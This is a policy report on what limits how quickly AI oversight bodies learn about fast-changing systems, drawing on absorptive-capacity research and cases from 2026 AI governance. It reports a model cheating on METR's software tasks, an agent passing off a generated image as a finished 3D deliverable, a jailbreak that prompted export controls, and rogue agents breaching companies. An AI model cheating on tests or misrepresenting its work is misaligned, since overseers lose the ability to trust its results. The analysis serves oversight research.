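# What limits how fast oversight institutions can learn about AI

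## Who oversees AI and what they have to learn

AI oversight means judging whether an AI system is acceptable, for example whether a company may sell it, whether it is safe enough to release, or whether a hospital or bank should let it handle a given task. Several kinds of organization do this work, only some of them with legal powers, and this report calls them all oversight bodies. They all need to know about systems that now change within months, so the value of their judgments depends heavily on how fast they can learn.

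### Four kinds of oversight body

A regulator applies law by deciding which duties fall on which system, whether a company has met them, and what happens if it has not. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. The timing differs a good deal between them. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and a later regulation moved several of the dates for high-risk systems. The European Commission, its AI Office and authorities in the member states enforce the Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so agencies use powers from older laws, and each deals with AI within the field it already supervises.

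A public testing institute, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, runs experiments on models and reports the results to officials. It usually makes fewer decisions than a regulator and has less time to make them. A 2026 executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). During the 30-day window, testers have to choose what to look for and judge whether their findings are serious enough to raise an alarm. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August, weeks after rogue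 AI agents had breached companies, that the finished framework covers hacking ability. In September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so state regulators and outside auditors could not use its method.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, audits developers' risk reports by judging whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In May 2026 it judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the argument relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and framing. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible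 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this review on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed, and Anthropic announced a stronger model four days later.

The last kind is the deploying firm, the business or public agency that uses an AI system. Its control staff decide whether to buy the system, which tasks to give it, what a person must still check and when to stop using it. Prabhakar and colleagues say government agencies need people who can test a system before use and people who can monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it. Staff have to revisit these decisions because the vendor keeps changing the product. Anthropic sends many queries about biology or cybersecurity to older, less capable models instead of its most capable general model, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. A laboratory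 that tests the product on chemistry problems and then relies on it for biology may therefore be using a different model from the one it tested.

### What there is to know

Oversight institutions need to know what an AI system can do, how it fails, how people use it, and which tests still give useful information.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the better measures of what AI systems can do because it consists of real work that professionals had already done. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, come from fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. An AI agent, meaning a model that works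 through a task in many steps with software tools, receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with people, so the rate is not a share of all remote jobs.

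In October 2025, the best agent on the index passed on 2.5% of projects. By the summer of 2026 the figure was 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the index. On November 9, Anthropic announced a new generation of models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its results table puts Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. That is an increase from six projects to about a hundred, out of 240, in thirteen months.

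Better equipment around the models accounts for part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent in its summer results a full desktop with more than thirty professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized drafts as a demanding client would. The split between better models and better equipment hardly matters to an overseer, since customers can equip their agents in much the same way. The speed of the change matters more. Someone who studied agents carefully in October 2025 could correctly conclude that they failed at nearly every real commission, but by November 2026 that conclusion was badly wrong.

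Overseers can know how often a system fails without knowing how it fails. In one architecture project from the same tests, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. A reviewer would pass the work unless they opened the 3D file. The time a job takes people is also a poor guide to whether agents will fail at it. The Center for AI Safety found that, across the index, agents did no worse on jobs that take people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music.

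How people use a system is harder for outsiders to see, because companies hold much of the evidence. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. A labor ministry would want this information, but here it comes from a developer and a platform that both have a commercial interest in the subject.

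Tests of AI models also become less informative over time. Mazeika and colleagues noted in 2025 that benchmarks of expert knowledge were becoming saturated. Once every strong model scores near the top, the scores no longer distinguish between them. Scores can also mislead when models cheat. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. A high score on such a task may mean that the model can do the work or that it found a way around it, and evaluators can tell which only if they know to check.

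### Knowledge, authority, access and budget

Proposals for better oversight often include more powers, access or money for oversight bodies. Each of these can help a body learn about an AI system, but a body can have any one of them and still not understand the system.

Authority is the legal power to make somebody act. The US government used it on Anthropic in June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 a directive barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon had found. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and gave an attacker no more help than other public models did. The company had an obvious interest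 in saying so, and officials may have had good grounds for caution. Still, the order also affected the government's own National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos build, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The Commerce Department dropped the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. At that point the government could stop a release, but the White House was still working on a systematic way to approve models.

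Access means being allowed to examine the system, talk to the people who built it and see their internal data. Few outsiders have had more access than METR had at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, with about fifteen interviews and internal records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On one composite benchmark score, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

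Anthropic had much of the most informative evidence blacked out of the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the assessors had seen it. The report says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain too. An oversight body's knowledge gap is its lag behind the frontier, the best knowledge about AI systems that anybody has at a given moment. The frontier is itself incomplete, so an overseer could close the gap completely and remain unsure because the developer is unsure.

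The case for treating budget and knowledge separately is less direct. Prabhakar and colleagues make the correct but general point that the size of an economy doesn't indicate how much its government spends on AI or whether that spending produces sound policy. The Remote Labor Index gives a more concrete example. Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens the human and AI deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned the judge on older models until its overall pass rate matched that of human graders, about 3%. When the Center tried it on two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

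An agency with a large budget could run such a judge on ten times as many projects and get a steadier number, but the number would still be wrong, because the error came from the judge and not from a shortage of trials. Money did help, since it also paid for the human graders who exposed the mistake. But the Center had to know enough to suspect, before it decided what to pay for, that a grader that worked on last year's models might fail on this year's.

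### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Writers on technology policy have long worried about speed, mostly that law moves more slowly than the technology it governs. This is called the pacing problem. *Regulating for the future*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, attributes part of the problem to a habit of "set and forget", in which governments write rules issue by issue and then neglect to revisit them.

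The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, explains why simply acting sooner does not solve the problem. Early in a technology's life, control is easy but nobody knows what effects to control for. By the time the effects are plain, firms and users have built so much around the technology that control is expensive and people resist it. According to the OECD, people accept rules more readily at the early stage, when the impacts are hard to know, than once the evidence is in.

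The speed of understanding is separate from both of these. In the Fable 5 episode, the government acted quickly, three days after the release, but it still had no settled way of judging the model when it reversed itself eighteen days later. A legislature could in principle speed up all its procedures without its regulators knowing any more than before. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) lists the two lags separately: technical capability can grow faster than organizations absorb it, and governance can respond too slowly to shape a development before it locks in.

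The Collingridge dilemma also assumes that knowledge arrives with time, so that whoever waits will at least be well informed. That is reasonable for a technology that changes slowly, such as cars, where decades of accident records describe roughly the same kind of machine. It may not hold for AI. Developers may replace a model before anyone has gathered much evidence about it, and some of what an overseer learned about the old model does not carry over to the new one. An overseer that waits could then end up with neither leverage nor knowledge. Whether it does depends on how fast it learns compared with how fast the systems change, and on whether it already has what an organization needs to learn from outsiders. Management researchers have studied this second condition in firms for decades. They call it absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it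 in and use it.

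## What absorptive capacity is and whether it applies to public bodies

Firms that do their own research tend to make better use of other people's. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) built a theory on that observation in *Absorptive Capacity*, which gave the term its standard definition. The last step in that definition is putting outside knowledge to commercial use.

Recognizing, taking in and using knowledge are three separate abilities, and an organization can have one without the next. Suppose a developer discloses in one sentence, deep in a long technical report, that the model behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use. An overseer with no background may not notice that the sentence matters. A better-informed one may notice but not see how far it undermines the report's other test results. Another may understand it perfectly and still go on issuing approvals, because nobody told the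 official who signs them.

### Prior knowledge, in people and in organizations

All three abilities rest on what Cohen and Levinthal call prior related knowledge, which ranges from basic skills and a shared vocabulary to familiarity with a field's latest results. They begin with individual memory, arguing that people store a new fact by linking it to concepts they already have, so a person with more concepts has more to link it to. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already knew what the programming concepts meant.

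Learning is therefore cumulative and goes best close to what the learner already knows, so expertise changes in small steps. When nobody can say which field the next useful idea will come from, a varied background is safer than a narrow one because some part of it is more likely to relate to the new idea. But knowledge of those varied fields has to be fairly deep. Cohen and Levinthal cite a psychological finding that learners who stop practising one type of problem before they have mastered it carry little over to the next.

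An organization's absorptive capacity depends on more than the capacities of its members, because what one person learns has to reach somebody who can use it, often in a different department and with different training. A gatekeeper, who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues, helps only if the colleagues know enough to follow the translation. People also need to know who else knows what. Cohen and Levinthal recommend that staff share some but not all of their knowledge, because people with identical training miss the same things, and people with nothing in common cannot explain to one another what they notice.

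They also doubt that a firm can simply buy the capacity it lacks. New recruits and consultants may know the technology, but they do not know the firm's procedures, needs and outside relationships, much of which nobody has written down. Similarly, a machine learning researcher who joins a regulator could judge whether a test is sound, but would need time to learn what kind of evidence holds up on appeal.

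### The test with research budgets

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity directly, so they looked for something that firms would do if it mattered. Economists had usually assumed that leaks discourage research, because a firm earns less from findings that its rivals can copy. But if a firm needs research of its own to make use of its rivals' findings, then leaks also give it a reason to do more. In simplified form, the model they had worked out a year earlier is:

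*z* = *M* + *γ*(*M*, *β*) × (*S* + *T*)

Here *z* is the technical knowledge a firm gains, *M* is its own research, *S* is the knowledge that leaks from its rivals, and *T* is the knowledge that universities, government laboratories and suppliers produce. *γ* is the share of that outside knowledge the firm absorbs. It rises with the firm's own research and falls as the difficulty of learning, *β*, increases.

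An extra unit of research adds one unit of knowledge directly. It also raises *γ*, and the firm gains that increase multiplied by all outside knowledge. Where anybody can pick up outside knowledge without special expertise, *γ* does not depend on *M*, so the indirect gain is zero. Where learning is hard, a firm that does no research absorbs very little, and each addition to its research makes more difference. Harder learning should therefore raise the return to a firm's own research and lead firms to spend more on it, especially where there is a lot of outside knowledge to absorb.

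To check this, Cohen and Levinthal used a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven sciences and several outside sources were to technical progress in their line of business. They combined it with Federal Trade Commission figures on research and development (R&D) spending from 1975 to 1977, covering 1,719 business units in 318 firms. Because they had no measure of how hard learning was, they assumed that knowledge is harder to absorb when its producers did not aim it at the firm's problems. They therefore treated physics as harder to absorb than metallurgy, and a university's findings as harder than an equipment supplier's.

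The results mostly matched the predictions. In one estimate, R&D spending was higher by 0.189 percent of sales for each additional point of relevance for a basic science, and lower by 0.080 percent of sales for each additional point for an applied science. The two figures differed significantly under all three estimation methods. Spending also responded most to universities as a source, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. This was the predicted order, although not every step in the ranking was statistically clear. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more of it leaked, contrary to the usual assumption, though this result fell just short of significance under one method.

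Although Cohen and Levinthal had classed computer science as an applied science, its effect on spending was close to that of some basic sciences. They attributed this to the field's rapid advance over two decades, since firms need more staff to keep up with a field that produces results faster. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it covers only one field. If it is right, though, AI in 2026 must be among the most demanding fields to keep up with, and an organization that wants to follow it would need an unusually large research effort of its own.

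The test is indirect. Industries that draw on physics and biology may do more research because it is more profitable there, whether or not it helps anyone absorb outside work. The finding about leaks is harder to explain that way, but a comparison of industries at one point in time cannot show which explanation is right.

The test is also hard to apply to overseers because it uses firms' spending to estimate the value of learning. This is reasonable if firms spend to make a profit. But a legislature sets an agency's budget, and may do so for reasons unrelated to how hard the subject is. A regulator's small research budget is therefore no evidence that research would not help it.

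### Potential and realized capacity

Zahra and George's *Absorptive Capacity* (2002) made the most influential revision. It describes absorptive capacity as a set of organizational routines for acquiring, assimilating, transforming and exploiting knowledge. The first two make up potential capacity, and the last two make up realized capacity. An organization can have a great deal of potential capacity but little realized capacity, as when a testing institute produces excellent reports that never alter a decision.

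The distinction between potential and realized capacity has some practical use because different arrangements seem to support each. *The capacity to innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018) cites earlier work in which job rotation, participation in decisions and links between departments mainly strengthened potential capacity, while close ties among staff and shared socialization mainly strengthened realized capacity. An agency that rotates its technical staff widely may therefore hear about more developments and still not act on them.

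Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin objected to the scheme in a 2007 reply, *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization*. They wanted to restore recognizing the value of knowledge as a separate first step, because organizations often fail at it, before they acquire anything. They also argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, not a step after it. An organization can assimilate knowledge that fits its existing ideas, but has to change those ideas when the knowledge doesn't fit. If so, transformation is as much a part of understanding knowledge as of using it, and the scheme draws the line between potential and realized capacity in the wrong place.

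This disagreement matters for overseers. A regulator used to certifying products that stay the same after approval can assimilate the news that a vendor has released a new version, because it has a procedure for new versions. But when it learns that a vendor sends some queries to one model and some to another, as Anthropic does with many questions about biology, it has to give up the assumption that there is one product to certify. On Zahra and George's account, a regulator that struggles to do this has understood the fact but failed to use it. On Todorova and Durisin's account, which seems closer to the truth, the regulator has not yet understood the fact, even if its staff can repeat it accurately.

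Todorova and Durisin also considered power, arguing that influential people inside and outside an organization affect which knowledge it values and uses. Marabelli and Newell (2014), in *Knowing, Power and Materiality*, still found the literature relatively silent on power. This gap matters more for a regulator than for most firms, because the companies it judges, and sometimes the ministers it answers to, may not want it to reach a certain conclusion.

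### What the evidence from firms supports

By the mid-2000s, the idea had spread much faster than the evidence for it. For *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, Lane, Koka and Pathak reviewed 289 papers from 14 journals. Most of them cited Cohen and Levinthal in passing, and only 64 discussed the concept in any depth. Lane and his coauthors complained that researchers had reified absorptive capacity, treating it as a thing that firms simply have, without stating their assumptions about it or checking that they had measured it.

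Cohen and Levinthal treated R&D spending as one cause of absorptive capacity. Later researchers often used it as the measure of absorptive capacity, then checked whether firms that spent more innovated more. But a firm's own research also produces inventions directly, the *M* in the equation above, so a positive result does not show that the firms absorbed anything from outside.

The main alternative is to ask managers how well their firm acquires and uses outside knowledge. The choice of method greatly affects the results. Zou and colleagues pooled 241 studies and calculated the average correlation between absorptive capacity and several outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

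| Outcome | Capacity measured from records, such as R&D spending | Capacity measured by survey |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation, all studies | 0.135 | 0.476 |
| Innovation, only studies with data over time | 0.041 | none |
| Knowledge received from other organizations | none | 0.394 |
| Financial performance, from accounts | −0.005 | 0.171 |
| Financial performance, as managers perceive it | none | 0.364 |

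Zou and colleagues call absorptive capacity a strong predictor of innovation. That is fair for the surveys, where it accounts for somewhat over a fifth of the variation in innovation between firms. It accounts for less than 2 percent when measured from records, and about a sixth of 1 percent in the studies that used data over time. The difference may be partly because R&D spending is a poor measure of the ability to learn. It is probably also because managers who think well of their firm rate both its learning and its results highly. The true relationship probably lies somewhere between the survey results and those from records, but the studies don't show where.

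Absorptive capacity seems to affect financial performance through learning and innovation. In Zou and colleagues' combined model, its direct effect on financial performance was 0.127, which fell to 0.005 once they accounted for innovation and knowledge transfer. They also found almost no overall relationship between absorptive capacity and firm size, and a very slightly negative one with firm age. Organizations evidently do not learn better merely by being old, even though prior knowledge is supposed to accumulate, so a regulator's long history is weak evidence that it learns well.

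*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) separated three things that other researchers had lumped together: what a firm invests in building knowledge, what it already knows, and its internal procedures for spreading knowledge. Researchers had measured investment most often, and it had the smallest average effect. If this carries over to oversight, budget and headcount, which governments publish most readily, are among the weaker signs of whether an agency can learn.

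The largest of these reviews, *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment* (Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues, 2024), has mixed implications for AI. It combined 145 studies covering 434,985 firms. The average effect of absorptive capacity on innovation was twice as large in low-tech industries as in high-tech ones, and it was weaker where the law protects intellectual property strongly. It was also almost twice as large in the smartphone era as before the internet or in its early years, which Stettler and colleagues attribute to information being easier to get.

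AI overseers work on a high-tech subject, and the companies they oversee keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. Stettler and colleagues found that absorptive capacity has smaller effects on innovation under both conditions. This need not contradict Cohen and Levinthal's view that difficult learning makes a firm's own research more valuable, because they were explaining how much firms invest in order to learn, while Stettler and colleagues studied how much innovation firms get from the capacity they have. Nearly every surviving firm in a high-tech industry may have a good deal of absorptive capacity, so having more would distinguish a firm less from its competitors. An overseer may need a large investment to learn about AI and get less from it than a comparable investment would bring in a simpler field.

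None of these reviews measured whether organizations judged anything correctly. They usually measured innovation, which is not an overseer's job. The outcome closest to an overseer's work is receiving knowledge from other organizations, for which Zou and colleagues had only surveys.

### What changes when the learner is an overseer

Little in the account of memory and communication is specific to business. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) point out that the idea of absorptive capacity can apply at many levels, from a single person to an industry, a nation or the European Union. Other parts of the theory, most obviously the role of profit, do depend on the learner being a firm.

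A firm that misjudges a technology loses customers and can see the loss in its accounts. An overseer that approves a bad system may hear about it much later or not at all. One that rejects a good system will probably never find out, since nobody uses it. This lack of feedback also affects when an organization looks for new knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal expected firms with modest absorptive capacity to search only after failing on a measure such as profit or market share. For an agency, the equivalent is usually a public failure, which comes late and may teach the agency little about the next system.

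A record of predictions could partly substitute for a profit figure. Before a model's release, a testing institute could write down which tasks it expects the model to complete and how often it expects failures, then compare these predictions with later tests and reported incidents. The record would be cruder than a balance sheet, and because models change every few months, the institute might finish scoring its predictions after most customers had moved to another model. But the institute would still learn whether its methods tend to be too lenient or too strict.

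For a firm, profit is also the test of whether knowledge has been applied. For an overseer, the closest equivalent is a decision that changes when the evidence does. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) extends absorptive capacity in this direction to "collective learning capacity", which covers networks of institutions instead of one organization with a single aim. It requires institutions to do five things: recognize and retain knowledge, pass it to one another, protect people who raise serious challenges, give someone authority to correct decisions, and keep workable alternatives open. The last condition is easy to overlook. A ministry may learn that its AI supplier's product is unreliable and have the legal right to leave, yet be unable to do so without rewriting its applications, moving its data and retraining its staff.

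Tran derived these conditions from 72 purposely chosen references and did not test them. The national statistics Tran examined largely do not measure correction or the possibility of exit. The conditions are useful mainly as a list of places where learning can stop after an organization has understood something. An organization that meets them still needs prior knowledge. In the Fable 5 episode, the US government had the authority to correct itself, but that authority did not help it determine which of its two decisions was right.

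The theory also assumes that the learner does research in the field. A firm's absorptive capacity is often a by-product of research it would have done anyway to develop new products. Most overseers don't develop AI systems, so they have to fund this capacity explicitly. In the equation, the direct return *M* is small for them, and nearly all the benefit of their own research comes through *γ*, the share of other people's knowledge that they can absorb. This research is easy to cut because it gives a budget committee few results to point to.

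Cohen and Levinthal argue that firms may do basic research less for any particular finding than for the background that lets them respond quickly when somebody else makes an advance. An agency could defend its own experiments to such a committee on the same grounds. Cohen and Levinthal also mention manufacturing experience and advanced training as ways to build this background. For a firm that deploys an AI system, daily use is something like manufacturing experience. For a testing institute, the substitute is running its own tests instead of reading the developer's results.

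Overseers also lack a firm's freedom to stay close to what it knows and leave a market it no longer understands. A medical regulator has to judge whatever applicants submit, and an agency responsible for banks or aircraft has to learn about AI once banks and airlines use it. An overseer can partly compensate by employing people with more varied backgrounds than its present caseload requires, as Cohen and Levinthal advise for uncertain conditions. It can also require companies to supply evidence in a form its staff can assess, a power that firms do not have over their competitors.

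Overseers have an advantage over firms because they usually gain when other agencies, auditors and universities know more and can find problems that the overseers missed. A firm gains less from knowledge once its rivals have it. Cohen and Levinthal's model therefore treats leaks as a loss that the benefits of learning may outweigh, whereas a public body may want what it learns to spread.

### Regulators of gene therapies and self-driving cars

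Researchers have studied absorptive capacity far less in public bodies than in firms. In *Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment* (2010), Gill Harvey and colleagues proposed that the concept could help explain why some public organizations perform better than others. But they were writing about organizations that provide services, and a hospital that adopts a better treatment has a different task from an agency that must decide whether the treatment is safe.

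The closest study to the overseer's situation is *Regulatory Capacity* (Keller and colleagues, September 2026), from the Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University. Keller and colleagues asked whether public regulators use any of the strategies described in the literature on firms. They compared two American cases in which a new technology might force regulators to acquire new expertise. The first was the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) handling of gene therapies, including those that use CRISPR gene editing, as they enter their first trials in people. The second was connected and autonomous vehicles, for which many federal, state and local bodies share responsibility.

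Keller and colleagues found that the agencies pursued several strategies at once, some of them familiar from firms. Unlike firms, the agencies also treated absorptive capacity as a public good. Through practices that Keller and colleagues call "convening" and "seeding", an agency spends its own resources to make people outside it better able to take in, translate and use new knowledge. One would expect this of an organization that benefits when its knowledge spreads to others. An AI testing institute would do the same if it published its methods and trained state regulators to use them. The White House did the opposite when it chose not to publish its framework for testing AI models.

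The study appears to be based on interviews described in *The capacity challenge* (2023), a public data archive. A team that included Keller interviewed 33 people, 19 on gene editing and 14 on vehicles, including agency staff, company leaders, scientists, consultants and lawyers. The team found them through public directories, committee rosters and LinkedIn, and then through recommendations from interviewees. Most interviews lasted about an hour. According to the archive, agencies made much the same investments as firms when they had the budget, and found other ways to strengthen their expertise when they did not. In many cases, they did not lag behind the private sector in technical understanding.

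That last finding is encouraging, but it only summarizes what people said. Nobody tested the regulators' knowledge or checked whether their decisions were right. The archive also describes the concept as never before applied to the public sector, which overlooks Harvey's work. The transcripts the team has released date from July 2018 to April 2020, so they cannot show how the agencies have coped since. Keller and colleagues mention declining support for public expertise.

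Both sets of regulators also control access to a market. The archive suggests that this helps them, because companies want official confirmation that their products are safe and so have reason to support the agency, including its budget and standing. Some AI overseers also control market access, but the American institute that receives voluntary previews of new models can neither approve nor block them. Companies may still want the institute's advice, but they have less to gain from defending its funding.

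The two cases differ in how well the new technology fitted the regulators' existing experience and procedures. In an earlier paper, Keller and Taymor (2019, *Public Sector Technical Capacity*) described the FDA as a likely best case, with unusually strong support from Congress. The agency maintained a visible presence in the scientific communities developing gene editing, and its experience with earlier gene therapies gave it an adequate foundation for the new ones. CRISPR treatments also fitted its existing procedure for experimental drugs.

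Vehicle regulators had no such fit with self-driving cars. One federal agency sets safety standards for vehicles and another oversees commercial trucks and buses, while state motor vehicle departments license drivers. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, so judging it required knowledge spread across agencies that had never had to combine it. Oversight of AI used in medicine, banking and hiring is similarly split among American regulators. Some will start with relevant background, as the FDA did with gene therapy, and others with almost none. How much this difference matters depends on whether late starters can catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal thought might be impossible in a fast-moving field.

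## Why early knowledge decides what can be learned later

Cohen and Levinthal call the inability to catch up lockout. Cohen and Levinthal argue that once a firm stops investing in its absorptive capacity in a fast-moving field, it may never again take in and use new knowledge from that field, however valuable the knowledge becomes. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Learning is cumulative. The more an organization knows about a field, the less it costs to learn the next thing.
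2. An organization needs some knowledge of a field to tell which developments in it matter.
3. The field keeps moving, so an organization that is not learning falls further behind.
4. Organizations pay for learning when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost.

An organization that did not invest early will therefore tend to underestimate what it would gain by starting, and will pay more if it does start. This can happen even if each decision was reasonable given what people there knew at the time. Cohen and Levinthal think this may explain some cases of "not invented here" syndrome, in which a firm dismisses outside ideas. The ideas may be too far from what the firm knows for anyone there to appreciate them.

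The worry that a company will struggle to return to a technology it has dropped is older than the theory that explains why. Cohen and Levinthal quote Robert Reich's 1987 complaint about Monsanto, which had stopped making a type of silicon: "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on."

### Cost and expectation

Either of two mechanisms can produce lockout on its own. Learning may take an agency too much effort, or the agency may underestimate what the knowledge is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that knowing how to test AI agents is worth 20 staff-years of effort to an agency. Learning it would take 12 staff-years for an agency that has tested earlier models and 30 for one that has not. The inexperienced agency may understand the value and still decline, because learning would take more effort than the knowledge is worth. Another agency could learn it in 12 staff-years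 but declines because it believes the knowledge is worth only 5.

An agency with both problems faces a cost of 30 and expects a benefit of 5, although the true benefit is 20. Correcting the estimate alone would not persuade it to start, because 20 is still less than 30. A grant of 12 alone would not be enough either, because the agency would still have to pay 18 for an expected benefit of 5. It would start only if it had both the grant and the correct estimate, since it would then pay 18 for an expected benefit of 20. The public may gain far more from the agency's competence than the agency does, which would justify the grant.

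The expectation mechanism concerns intermediate advances, which are early signs of what a technology will become. In *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* (1994), Cohen and Levinthal argue that absorptive capacity helps a firm predict technological advances more accurately as well as exploit them. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores up to the summer of 2026 was one such sign, and the best agent's pass rate then more than doubled by November. In the summer, staff who had run agents themselves could ask what had caused the rise and whether that cause would produce further gains, while staff without that experience might have noted that agents still failed most projects and put the subject off for a year.

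Cohen and Levinthal's 1994 paper also contains a mathematical model of how firms decide to invest in absorptive capacity, but the model only weakly supports the argument. A published reply, *Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"*, praised the idea but found several internal inconsistencies in the mathematics. For example, the way the model's firms maximize profit did not seem to fit how sophisticated they are at assessing probabilities.

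The Bernard Madoff case shows how people with different backgrounds can read the same signals differently. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, until he confessed in 2008. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had enough information to investigate him for it in 1992, according to the internal report described in Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. One team that examined his business consisted entirely of lawyers with experience in general litigation, not options trading. A separate review for the SEC found that two examination teams lacked the expertise to identify signs of fraud. When the former money manager Harry Markopolos supplied evidence in 2005, enforcement staff doubted it almost immediately, and the attorney who did most of the work had never dealt with broker-dealer issues, according to Benefits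 Canada.

Private firms that looked at the same warning signs as the SEC concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise, although they had no power to demand information from him, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. The comparison supports the premise that people need background knowledge to interpret warning signs, but ignorance was not the only cause of the SEC's failure. The private firms had money at stake, and the SEC never verified Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party, a check that takes persistence more than expertise.

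Economists have studied the cost mechanism in whole countries. In *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004) try to explain why the income of the richest group of countries rose from 3 times that of the poorest group in 1820 to 19 times in 1998. A latecomer has more to copy and can skip the leaders' mistakes, but in their model copying takes skill, and the skill required rises as the leading technology becomes more complex. A country slightly behind ends up growing as fast as the leaders, while one too far behind loses absorptive capacity faster than copying can make up for it. Such a country may have only a limited time to join the leaders, after which adopting their policies no longer works.

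An agency is much smaller than a country, and it can hire from abroad in a way that a country's whole workforce cannot. But the model does show that a learner can both benefit from copying and be held back by ignorance, and that the outcome depends on how far behind it starts.

### Regulators that wait for incidents

Cohen and Levinthal point out that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to judge how much absorptive capacity is worth. A public agency faces this difficulty twice, because it has to see the need itself and then persuade a finance ministry or a legislature that may know even less. Even an informed agency can be unable to build more capacity if its funders are uninformed.

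An organization's expertise also affects when it looks for new knowledge. In an older theory by James March and Herbert Simon, an organization starts searching when its results fall short of a target. Cohen and Levinthal add that the target itself depends on expertise. Organizations that follow a technology closely, such as their examples Hewlett-Packard and Sony, set their targets by what it makes possible, so they start looking before anything has gone wrong. An organization with little expertise sets its targets by ordinary results, so it waits for a failure, notices few opportunities in the meantime, and keeps its targets low.

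Firms that learn only from failures can survive alongside firms that aggressively pursue technical opportunities, but Cohen and Levinthal expect this only where competition is fairly mild. In semiconductors, they note, only the aggressive firms appear to survive. Competition hardly ever closes a regulator, so a regulator that learns only from failures can continue to do so for decades.

Years without incidents can make this worse. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes superstitious learning, in which people feel sure that experience has taught them something but have misjudged which actions led to which results. This happens easily when almost anything the organization does would count as a success. If an agency's target is to have no major AI incident, and few companies in its field use AI for anything important yet, it will meet the target even if its inspections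 are poor, and its staff will reasonably conclude that the inspections work.

A regulator that waits for incidents to learn from must be able to recognize them. If an insurer's AI agent wrongly rejects several hundred claims, the complaints office may record the resulting complaints as separate, ordinary disputes. If the agency starts learning only after an incident too large to miss, it will have little background, and ministers will want an answer within weeks.

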